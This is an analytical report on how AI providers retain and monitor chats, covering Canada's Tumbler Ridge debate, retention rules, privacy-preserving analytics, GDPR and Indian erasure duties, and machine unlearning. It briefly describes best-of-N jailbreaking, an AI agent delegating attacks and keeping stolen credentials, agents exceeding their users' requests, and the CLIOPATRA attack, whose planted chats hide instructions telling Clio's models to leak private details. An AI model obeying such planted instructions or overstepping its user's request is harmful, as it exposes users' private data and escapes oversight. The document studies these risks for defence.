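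OpenAI failed because it misjudged how dangerous the user was, not because of consent rules. It had the conversations, its software flagged them and its staff read them. Canada's federal privacy law would not have prevented it from reporting the user either, since the law allows companies to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, or to report a crime they reasonably believe is about to happen.

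The second account is more relevant to the conflict argument. To recognise a banned person who comes back, a provider must keep some information about her, perhaps a phone number or a payment card, after her account has closed. If banned users could have all of that erased on request, the provider could not recognise them. Reviewing old decisions also depends on keeping data. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. OpenAI can do this only if it still has the messages. Solomon later said that OpenAI had agreed to such a review, but the company's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit, which published *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

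Ministers first told OpenAI that if it didn't change its safety protocols quickly, the government would do so through legislation, The Logic reported. In the letter, OpenAI promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and further work on its referral criteria.

Several lawsuits followed. Some claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

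That may be true, but nobody has shown it. A call in June 2025 would have come about eight months before the shooting. Its effect would have depended on what the police found and could legally do, and on the shooter's access to weapons and mental-health care. Giansante lists both kinds of access among the matters the authorities were still investigating in May.

The federal government has since proposed Bill C-34, which would regulate large social media platforms and chatbots. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a new Digital Safety Commission would have to issue guidelines on when chatbot companies should notify the RCMP, but the companies would not be required to report dangerous users. They would have to tell the Commission how they decide whether to call the police, how often they call and in what circumstances. They would also have to publish most of this information,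 but not the circumstances.

If a user expresses an intention to kill themselves or seriously harm someone, the bill would require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. The bill explicitly does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. These provisions are compatible because a chatbot already processes every message and can react to a threat without anyone searching an archive. The bill would require social media companies to preserve violent or terrorist content for a year after removing it, but it has no such rule for chatbots.

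*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) reports that the bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 5 December 2026, with amendments due in the new year.

### The case against more surveillance and police referral

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), Canadian law professor Michael Geist thinks Tumbler Ridge is a bad reason to require more reporting. He accepts that, in hindsight, it would have been better to report the account, but argues that a legal duty would push companies to watch their users more closely. If the threshold for reporting is too low, people could face a police investigation over something they typed in private. He also doubts that the duty would stay limited to chatbots, since technology companies also handle emails, text messages and stored documents. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy similarly warns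 against simply requiring companies to monitor and report private conversations, and would rather regulate how chatbots are designed.

Arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose an assistant has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning a killing, and a classifier catches 45 of them while wrongly flagging one in every 10,000 of the others. (These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown.) It would flag about 50,000 harmless people along with the 45, so about one in 1,100 flagged users would be planning a killing. If the company reported every flag, the police would spend nearly all their time on harmless people, such as novelists, angry teenagers and people with morbid curiosity.

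If human reviewers dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and none of the real threats, the police would receive about 545 reports, of which one in twelve would be right. Many people would accept eleven mistaken police visits to stop a murder, although they might not if they were the ones visited. False alarms are therefore a strong objection to automatic reporting but a much weaker one to reporting after careful review, although that review also means that strangers read more private conversations.

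Giansante argues that AI companies should have a legal duty to report, as banks do for suspicious transactions and health professionals do for patients who pose a serious threat. She says the companies should not be free to set their own thresholds and face no consequences for getting them wrong. Her complaint about accountability is convincing, but her comparisons are less so. A psychiatrist has examined the patient and can ask another question, while a reviewer sees only text from someone who may be writing fiction. Banks risk a penalty for missing a suspicious payment but seldom for reporting an innocent one, so they tend to report too much, and an AI company with the same incentives would too.

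Reporting could also keep people from seeking help. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may tell a chatbot because they are afraid to tell anyone else. If they expect this to lead to a police visit, they may tell nobody, and the assistant can't calm them down or direct them to a doctor. The number of people who would react this way is unknown, but most of them would never have hurt anyone.

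Geist would start by having companies publish the standards they use to escalate a case and the number of disclosures they make to the authorities each year. If the companies' standards prove too strict, he wants the government to help develop uniform ones. Publishing the standards would have let outsiders question OpenAI's requirement of "credible and imminent planning" before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, though that alone wouldn't have saved anyone.

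Bill C-34 adopts much of Geist's proposal, but the guidelines it calls for could still produce the over-reporting he fears. They would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone causing death or serious bodily harm. This threshold is far lower than OpenAI's in 2025 and doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so many angry conversations could meet it. The Commission could set a narrower standard when it decides which of these cases a company should report to the police, and the bill requires it to take privacy into account.

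The lack of a formal reporting duty may also help the bill survive in court. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's review of the bill against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. That right restrains the state, not private companies, but the more the state tells a company which private conversations to hand over, the easier it is to argue that the company is searching them on the state's behalf.

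## How much user data does safety monitoring need?

Most safety monitoring needs much less than an archive of everyone's chats. A provider can check a message as it arrives without storing it, and can measure trends without knowing who the users are. It needs stored text linked to an account mainly to spot a pattern across several chats or to investigate an incident. This matters because a European provider that monitors chats without consent must show that each use of data is necessary.

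| Task | User's identity | Full text | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a message as it arrives | Not needed | Needed until the reply goes out | None |
| Spot a pattern across one user's chats | An account number is enough | Usually needed | Weeks, or longer for slow patterns |
| Investigate an incident later | Needed if someone must act on it | Needed | Until the investigation ends |
| Measure trends across all users | Not needed | Needed only while software extracts the figures | None after the count, except to check it |

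A request for a nerve-agent recipe is dangerous whoever sends it, so the provider can block it and discard the text. Other misuse looks harmless when each message is read alone. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as one reason to keep prompts long enough to compare them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that Anthropic has also documented an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials between sessions.

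A provider could detect some misuse without keeping the text of messages. If it stored only a risk score for each message, two hundred borderline scores from one account in an hour would suggest a jailbreak attempt. But if an attacker splits a harmful task into parts that each look innocent, every part gets a low score, and the scores don't reveal the plan.

Investigations need the most data, and nobody can predict when one will be necessary. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days couldn't reassess a case like the Tumbler Ridge shooter's eight months later. But an investigation doesn't always need the user's name. An engineer studying why a model's flattering replies led a user to quit his job needs the conversation but not the user's email address.

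### How long providers keep chats

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describe similar rules for ordinary ChatGPT and Claude chats, but differ more in what they specify for flagged chats.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
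| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans, unless flagged |
| Flagged chat | Longer than 30 days if security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years |
| Safety classifier's score | Normally up to 30 days in developers' logs | Up to 7 years after a flag |
| Chat used for training | A de-identified copy may outlast deletion | Up to 5 years, de-identified |

Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but providers can still store them for safety monitoring. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, and Anthropic keeps incognito chats on business plans for longer if its classifiers flag them. The 30-day period is a choice rather than a technical minimum, since Google keeps Gemini chats for only 72 hours when a user turns off activity saving.

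Scores can be kept for seven years, the longest period in the table, so a score can remain on file for five years after the chat that would explain it is deleted. A score reveals less than a transcript, but a record that a classifier once flagged someone's account for self-harm is still sensitive, and without the transcript it is hard to show that the classifier was wrong.

Anthropic (2025) introduced the five-year storage period when it asked users of its personal plans whether it could train on their chats. A user who agrees to training therefore also agrees to much longer storage. Courts can also override a provider's deletion schedule, as in 2025, when the court in the *New York Times* lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

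### What zero retention means

Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, usually for the API, through which developers send requests to a model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the older form, under which the company doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer, except to meet legal duties or combat misuse. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

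OpenAI normally keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Under a zero-retention contract, the logs leave out the customer's content, but if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI still keeps the image for a person to review. OpenAI may also stop applying a customer's zero-retention terms to a model to investigate or prevent severe risks, after telling the customer in writing. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

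In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that chats with its most capable models be kept for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. By default, its staff can't read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open them under controlled conditions, for example after an automated flag. A log records each access, and the reviewers can't alter it.

Many regulated companies found it hard to use the models on those terms. In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which Axios contrasted with Anthropic's rule in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September and opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, 2026).

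In Anthropic's system, the customer can store its chats in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of those chats for problems such as stolen credentials or attempts to build cyber weapons. It can also detect when an agent exceeds its user's request, for instance by breaking into an internal database. When it finds a problem, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team then reads the conversations in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic.

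OpenAI receives a little more information. According to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company gets the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. Its staff don't see the content unless the customer chooses to share it, perhaps to appeal.

In these systems, "zero retention" means the provider's staff have no readable archive, but the text still exists. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that analysing each interaction and immediately discarding it isn't enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse. The monitoring still needs about as much data, but someone other than the provider holds it. This protects a bank's secrets from an AI company, but it doesn't stop the bank from reading its employees' chats.

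The design would be hard to extend to private users. A company's security team can investigate an employee, but a person planning a poisoning at home would be the suspect and would also hold the evidence. Anthropic's zero-retention terms exclude its personal plans, and Private Safety Processing doesn't cover ChatGPT's personal plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out.

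### Measuring trends without reading chats

A provider can learn how people use its assistant without anyone reading their conversations. Anthropic built an early system for this, which *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The meal-plan conversation would pass through the system as follows.

1. A language model reads the chat and answers a fixed question about it, such as what task the user wants done. It has instructions to leave out private details, so it might write "plan cheap meals during pregnancy".
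2. Another model turns that answer into an embedding, the list of numbers described earlier. A method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into *k* groups. It starts with *k* centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. The system drops any group with too few chats or too few separate accounts.
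4. A language model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A further model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. The system arranges the groups under broader headings. An analyst sees something like "meal planning in pregnancy" and a number of chats, but not the woman's conversation.

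Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. To test its accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy is probably somewhat lower on real conversations, which change topic more than artificial ones. In Anthropic's own audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information.

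When Anthropic uses Clio to find abusers, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single chat broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were acting together and banned them. Clio reduced the number of chats that people had to read, but Anthropic still needed the transcripts and the account numbers.

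Researchers dispute whether the research version is as private as Anthropic believes. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio loaded with artificial medical chats and real chats from a public dataset. Their attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn her disease.

If Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 chats, the attacker plants 49 that mention the target's age, gender and symptom. The target's chat may then join them and bring the group up to 50. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions telling Clio's models to copy private details into the group's description, which the attacker reads once the provider publishes it. The attack revealed the disease in up to 65 per cent of the target chats, and the attacker was almost never wrong when confident. The model that checks descriptions for private information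 missed major leaks.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026, the company let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each use it to study about 250,000 conversations. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't consider attackers who plant chats and learn about a study from the researchers running it. Anthropic had considered planted chats but thought them impractical, partly because each study uses only a random sample.

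Sampling is a better defence than Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge. If a study samples one chat in a thousand, an attacker has to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat still has only a one in a thousand chance of being included, however many chats the attacker plants. Much of the system's protection therefore comes from sampling, and a provider that ran the same system on every chat would lose that part.

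URANIA, a later system, offers a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Roughly, adding or removing any one chat can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11. The guarantee holds whatever the other chats contain, even if an attacker planted some of them. To provide it, URANIA adds randomness to the results, which can hide small groups such as dangerous users.

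Aggregate results are also hard to check. If a researcher asks the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong, and the totals will overstate the harm. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", but admits that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying chats (Anthropic, 2026).

### Why most flags are false alarms

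Suppose a provider handles 100 million chats, and 1 in 100,000 is dangerous. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the dangerous chats and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. (These figures are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |

About 0.94 per cent of the flags are right: 950 / (950 + 99,999). Catching all 1,000 dangerous chats would raise this only to 0.99 per cent. For half of the flags to be right while still catching 950, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless chat in 105,000, instead of one in 1,000.

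At two minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 3,365 hours, or 420 eight-hour working days. Reviewers would read about 105 harmless chats for every dangerous one, and they may start to skim if they come to expect false alarms.

The harmless chats they read would often be unusually private. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information. The classifiers also wrongly flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, but caught only 31 per cent of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The researchers treated another Claude model's ratings as correct, so some of these mistakes may be that model's. Still, 95 per cent looks optimistic for some kinds of misuse.

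A second automated check can greatly reduce the number of harmless chats that reviewers read. If a slower, more careful model kept 95 per cent of the true flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones, reviewers would see about 900 dangerous chats and 1,000 harmless ones. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. The second model would also be more accurate if it could see the user's earlier chats, since a question about untraceable poisons looks less suspicious if the user has been writing a detective novel. Keeping less data can therefore lead to more false alarms, and to strangers reading more harmless conversations.

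Keeping only flagged chats would still shrink the archive from 100 million chats to about 101,000, but more than 99 per cent of those would be harmless. Anthropic's two-year limit covers chats that its automated systems flag as violations. Under a similar rule, thousands of people could have a chat stored for two years because an automated system flagged it by mistake. A provider could avoid most of this by deleting a chat as soon as a reviewer clears it.

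The 50 dangerous chats that the classifier missed would be gone, and the provider would have trouble estimating how many there were. They make up about one in two million of the unflagged chats, so a random sample of 100,000 would probably contain none. The provider could instead write dangerous test chats and count how many the classifier catches, but that only tests for dangers the provider has thought of.

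### What a provider misses if it keeps less

Harms that develop slowly are the hardest to detect when a provider keeps chats only briefly. Over six months, a user might come to rely on an assistant for all his company, or become convinced that his neighbours are spying on him. The individual chats might not be alarming, and a 30-day archive would show only the latest stage. The provider could keep a monthly score for each account instead of the text, but a series of scores for loneliness or delusion is a mental-health record, and arguably more intrusive than the chats.

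Misuse spread over many accounts is also hard to spot without records that connect them. A system that examined one account at a time would have missed the keyword accounts that Clio found. Storing chats in each business customer's own systems may make detection harder, because the evidence against an attacker who uses credentials stolen from ten companies would be split across ten storage systems, each with its own encryption keys.

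Aggregate analysis can't replace stored chats for finding rare cases. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. The minimum group size that hides the woman with the meal plan also hides the only user asking how to poison a reservoir. A provider has to detect that user's request when it arrives or find it later in stored chats.

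Even a provider that kept all its user data would miss some misuse. An attacker can ask Claude for one part of a plan, ChatGPT for another and a model on his own computer for the rest, so each company would see only a conversation that is harmless on its own.

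## What must be erased when a user withdraws consent?

When a user withdraws consent, a provider that relied on it to keep a memory must stop using that memory and erase it, along with any profile or inference that still reveals the same fact. The provider may keep records that have another legal ground, such as security logs, and India's one-year retention rule requires it to archive a copy. If the provider has also trained a model on the user's chats, what it must erase depends on whether the model's weights contain personal data, and regulators disagree about that.

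### The duties in both laws

| | GDPR | DPDP Act |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing | At any time, as easily as consenting | At any time, with comparable ease |
| Earlier use | Stays lawful | Stays lawful |
| Erasure | Without undue delay, if no other legal ground remains | On withdrawal, or when the purpose ends if that is earlier |
| Main exceptions | Legal duties under EU or national law, legal claims, some research | Retention that a law requires, with separate exemptions for legal claims, offences and research |
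| Right to object | Yes, to uses based on legitimate interests | None |

Article 7 of the GDPR, *Conditions for consent*, also requires the provider to tell the user, before she consents, that she can withdraw her consent. If she turned memory on with one tap, the provider can't make her email a support desk to turn it off. Withdrawal affects only future use, so if the assistant used the fact that she is pregnant to plan her meals last week, that use remains lawful.

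The duty to erase comes from Article 17 of the GDPR, the *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*. The user doesn't have to request erasure separately. In a Hungarian case (C-46/23, 2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that the article gives people a right to request erasure and also requires the controller to erase data without a request. The case concerned unlawfully used data, but the Court relied on wording that also covers withdrawn consent.

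The provider also can't keep the note by switching to another legal ground without telling the user. The EDPB's guidelines on consent rule that out, and hardly any other ground would cover a note about a pregnancy.

The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists five exceptions: free expression, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Legal duties and legal claims matter most to an assistant's provider. If a user sues over a dangerous answer, for example, the provider can keep that conversation to defend itself, but it can't keep all users' conversations in case one of them sues.

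Companies often get these exceptions wrong. In 2025, 32 European authorities questioned 764 organisations about erasure, and more than a dozen of the authorities reported problems with the exceptions. Some organisations applied them automatically, without considering each request. The authorities rated overall compliance as "average".

If the provider relies on legitimate interests, the user has no consent to withdraw and must object under Article 21 instead. The provider must then erase the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue processing it. While they dispute the objection, the user can demand restriction under Article 18, which lets the provider store the data but not otherwise use it. The provider must always honor an objection to direct marketing.

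India's Act, as published on India Code, makes the user bear the consequences of withdrawing consent. Its example is an online shop whose customer withdraws consent after paying for an order. The shop may stop taking new orders from her, but must keep using her data to deliver the goods she has paid for. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, a law firm, concludes that a company no longer has to provide a service that needs the data. That seems right for the memory feature. But a provider that shut off the whole assistant because someone withdrew consent to memory would have a weak legal case, since the assistant works without memory and consent has to be unconditional.

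Section 8(7) of India's law allows a company to keep data after a user withdraws consent only if a law makes that necessary. Unlike the GDPR, it has no general exception for data held on another legal ground. Section 17 separately exempts data use that is necessary for "enforcing any legal right or claim". A company that is being sued may not count as enforcing one, so the GDPR's wording, which also covers defending claims, is safer for it.

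Section 8(7) can require erasure even if the user has not withdrawn consent. If the woman in Pune asked for weekly menus until her baby was born, the provider should erase the pregnancy note after the birth, because the purpose has ended.

### Five actions with different effects

Products offer several controls that users can easily take for the same thing.

| What the user does | Legal effect | What may be left |
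|---|---|---|
| Turns memory off | Withdraws consent, if memory relied on consent | Notes, if the switch only stops the assistant from reading them |
| Deletes one memory | Asks for erasure of that fact | The transcript and any profile that contains the fact |
| Deletes a chat | Asks for erasure of that transcript | Notes that the assistant took from it |
| Objects to a use | Ends a use based on legitimate interests, with exceptions | Data the provider uses on other grounds |
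| Closes the account | Ends the contract and, in practice, all consents | Records a law requires, flagged chats, de-identified copies |

The first row causes the most trouble. A provider may want to keep the notes after a user turns memory off, in case she turns it on again, which would be convenient for some users. But storing personal data counts as using it under both laws, so it needs a legal ground, and she has just removed the only one. The provider could solve this by offering two buttons, "Pause memory and keep my notes" and "Turn off memory and erase my notes". A user who chooses the first has agreed to the storage.

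Deleting one memory is harder to interpret. Someone who removes "The user is pregnant" might want the assistant to forget the pregnancy everywhere, or might only be correcting an outdated note after a birth. If the provider doesn't ask which she meant, it should assume that she wants the fact erased everywhere, because wrongly keeping health data may harm her much more than wrongly erasing a menu preference.

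Someone who stops using an assistant has done none of the five things. India's Rules set a three-year limit for inactive users of very large shopping, gaming and social media services, with a warning at least 48 hours before erasure. AI assistants aren't on that list, so their providers have to work out for themselves when it is "reasonable to assume" that the purpose has ended.

### Notes, profiles and search indexes

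The saved note is the easiest part to erase because it is a row in a database. Once the provider deletes the row, the assistant can no longer read the note.

Information the system derived from the note is harder to erase. Suppose the assistant used the pregnancy to write "avoid raw-milk cheese and swordfish until March", and a background process added "expecting a baby" to her profile. Both reveal the pregnancy, so both must be erased. The inference that money is tight came from the remark about her brother, so it can stay if it had its own legal ground. To tell these cases apart, a provider needs a record of what each note was derived from. The cards in Chen and colleagues' system link to the original conversation, which would help, but a profile that a model rewrites every night from fifty conversations has no such links unless someone builds them in.

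The simplest way to remove a fact from a user's profile is to delete the profile and build a new one from the remaining data. If that data includes a chat about a pregnancy, the new profile will include the pregnancy again. The provider therefore has to exclude that chat from recall or block the subject. The block should be general, such as "save nothing about health", because a rule that reads "don't save the pregnancy" would itself record the pregnancy.

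When a user withdraws her consent to being remembered across conversations, the withdrawal covers that purpose. The chat itself can stay in her history if she wants to keep it for the recipes and has agreed to that storage.

Search indexes are easy to overlook. To search by meaning, the system stores an embedding of each note, which is a list of numbers. An embedding of "The user is pregnant" is as much health data as the note itself, although people sometimes treat embeddings as anonymous because nobody can read them. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to turn embeddings back into text. It recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly, and the pregnancy note is much shorter.

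Deleting an embedding may also take time. Many search databases first mark an entry as deleted, so that searches skip it immediately, and free the space only in a later clean-up. Legally, the provider hasn't finished deleting the embedding until the clean-up runs, so it ought to know how often that happens.

### Backups, logs and other companies' copies

Backups protect users as well as companies, and editing a backup can damage it. The European Data Protection Board accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable. In those cases, it expects the organisation to track erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup. A list of erased record numbers is enough for this, without the records' contents.

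Half of the authorities in the 2025 exercise had concerns about backups, and many organisations waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one. Waiting a month may be acceptable, but a year is hard to reconcile with "without undue delay". European regulators have not agreed on a limit.

Service logs often have a legal ground other than consent, so a provider doesn't have to erase all of them when a user withdraws consent to memory. Legitimate interests can support keeping a record that someone logged in from a certain address on 20 May, because it helps the provider detect stolen accounts. But they don't cover health data, so they can't support a log that repeats the text of the pregnancy note. A provider that wants to keep logs after withdrawal should therefore leave the notes' contents out of them and record something like "note 4,817 deleted".

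In every jurisdiction, the provider should keep a record of the user's consent after she withdraws it. Article 7 of the GDPR and section 6(10) of the Indian Act require the provider to be able to prove that she consented. For that it needs the date she consented, the wording she saw and the date she withdrew, but not the note.

Both laws extend to processors, such as a hosting firm. The Indian Act requires the company to make its processors stop processing the data and then erase it, and the GDPR achieves the same result through the company's contract with each processor. A company that deletes a note from its own servers but leaves a copy with the hosting firm that runs its search index has not complied.

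Erasure is harder with connected tools, since many belong to companies that decide for themselves how to use the data. If the assistant told a supermarket to leave certain cheeses out of a grocery order because the customer was pregnant, Article 19 of the GDPR requires the provider to tell the supermarket about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The EU's Court of Justice recognized a similar duty in *Proximus* (C-129/21, 2022), where a phone company had to pass on a subscriber's withdrawal to the other companies that exchanged directory data with it. The supermarket may still need to keep its invoice for the tax office, but it doesn't need to keep the reason the cheeses were left out.

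India's Act has no equivalent duty to notify independent companies, but it gives users a right to learn which other companies received their data and what data each received. The woman in Pune could therefore find out about the supermarket and write to it herself.

### The court order that kept deleted chats

A provider can be prevented from deleting data as promised for reasons unrelated to privacy law, as an American lawsuit showed. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. On 13 May 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered even temporary chats, which Willison called "very worrying" in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

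It applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most developers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not apply to Enterprise and education customers, or to developers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had no logs from them to keep. OpenAI appealed, stored the material separately, and gave access only to a small legal and security team.

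The two sides then settled this part of the dispute. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains, mostly news sites, that the newspapers had listed, regardless of where the users were.

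OpenAI described the remaining archive as limited data from April to September 2025. The archive presumably starts in April because chats that users deleted that month were still within the 30-day period before erasure when the judge made the order. A user in Mumbai who deleted a chat in June 2025 may therefore still have a copy in the archive, while a user in Paris who did the same probably doesn't.

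The order was hard for OpenAI to reconcile with the GDPR. The regulation's exception for legal duties covers only duties under the law of the EU or a member state, so it doesn't cover an American order. The exception for legal claims fits better because it doesn't specify which country's courts must hear the claim. But it requires the data to be necessary for the claim, and OpenAI itself called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary". On its own page, OpenAI answered the question of whether the order violated the GDPR by saying only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand.

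Once India's Act is in force, companies there will have clearer grounds for keeping data under a foreign court order after a user withdraws consent. Section 7(e) lets them use data without consent to comply with a foreign judgment or order about contractual or civil claims, and a copyright suit is a civil claim. This may not be good for users, because a foreign litigant could have their deleted chats preserved without anyone weighing their interests.

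### Training sets

Consent to memory and consent to training are separate, so withdrawing one doesn't withdraw the other. If a user withdraws her consent to training, the provider must remove her chats from the data it will use to train future models. Training it has already finished with her consent remains lawful.

Providers often keep de-identified copies instead of deleting the data, and whether that counts as erasure depends on how thoroughly they remove identifying details. European authorities found several organisations that had only masked some details or replaced names with codes, which doesn't meet the GDPR's standard for deletion. Chats are especially hard to anonymise because the details in them can identify someone without a name. If a user mentions that she is pregnant and teaches the cello in a small town, her neighbours would recognise her.

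### Do the weights contain personal data?

The GDPR covers only personal data, so a provider has nothing to erase from a model unless its weights contain some. If they do, storing and running the model after the user withdraws consent still uses their data, and that use isn't lawful just because the original training was.

In May 2024, the joint conference of German data-protection authorities issued guidance on AI that treats filtering a chatbot's answers as useful but generally not as erasure, because the data may still be in the model. Hamburg's authority took a less strict view in a discussion paper that July. It argued that language models store no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and turns it into statistical relations. On that view, people have rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not over the model.

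The EDPB rejected Hamburg's general rule in its December 2024 opinion. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of getting it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Authorities have to assess each model separately. If a developer used data unlawfully, authorities can order the developer to erase part of the training set or, in some cases, the whole model.

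Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, then consulted on memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce personal data from its training word for word. The Law Society Gazette's *German AI consultation open to Irish submissions* (2025) reported that the regulator thought the EDPB's finding raised "significant questions". The BfDI asked for technical evidence by the end of August 2025.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a position closer to the EDPB's than to that of Hamburg's data protection authority. In its guidance on AI, the ICO accepts that a model can contain personal data and warns that an erasure request may then require retraining or deleting the model. In December 2024, it added that it needed to do more work to understand when generative models present this risk.

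The EDPB's approach is the most sensible, because models differ. A Munich court found in November 2025, in a copyright case, that OpenAI's models had memorised well-known song lyrics and that the weights therefore contained copies. But the lyrics appear on thousands of websites. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) showed that models reproduce a passage more often the more times it occurs in the training data, and that larger models memorise more. A pregnancy that someone mentions in one chat is therefore unlikely to be recoverable, though it is hard to prove this for a particular person.

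There is precedent for deleting models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, destroy face-recognition software it had developed with users' photos. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. But the order was a sanction for deceiving users, and regulators are unlikely to demand that a company destroy a large language model because one user withdrew consent.

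### What machine unlearning can show

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of some training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Training involves randomness, so the same data can produce different models. Unlearning a user's chats is exact if each possible model is as likely to result from unlearning as from retraining without those chats. A weaker version allows these probabilities to differ by a small factor, as differential privacy does.

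The sure way to remove a user's data from a trained model is to retrain from scratch without it. Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining faster in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. A deletion then requires retraining only the model for the affected part, from a point before the deleted data came in. This was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining on two small datasets, but only 1.36 times faster on a demanding image task. It also replaces one strong model with several weaker ones, so it is poorly suited to a large assistant.

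Researchers have therefore tried to edit trained language models, for instance by training them further to make worse predictions on the text they should forget. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods on models with seven billion parameters, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods stopped the model from repeating the text, at least partly. But with all but one, an attacker could still detect that the text had been in the training data or that someone had tried to remove it. Many also made the model worse at other things, and they worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, as they would for a provider with millions of users.

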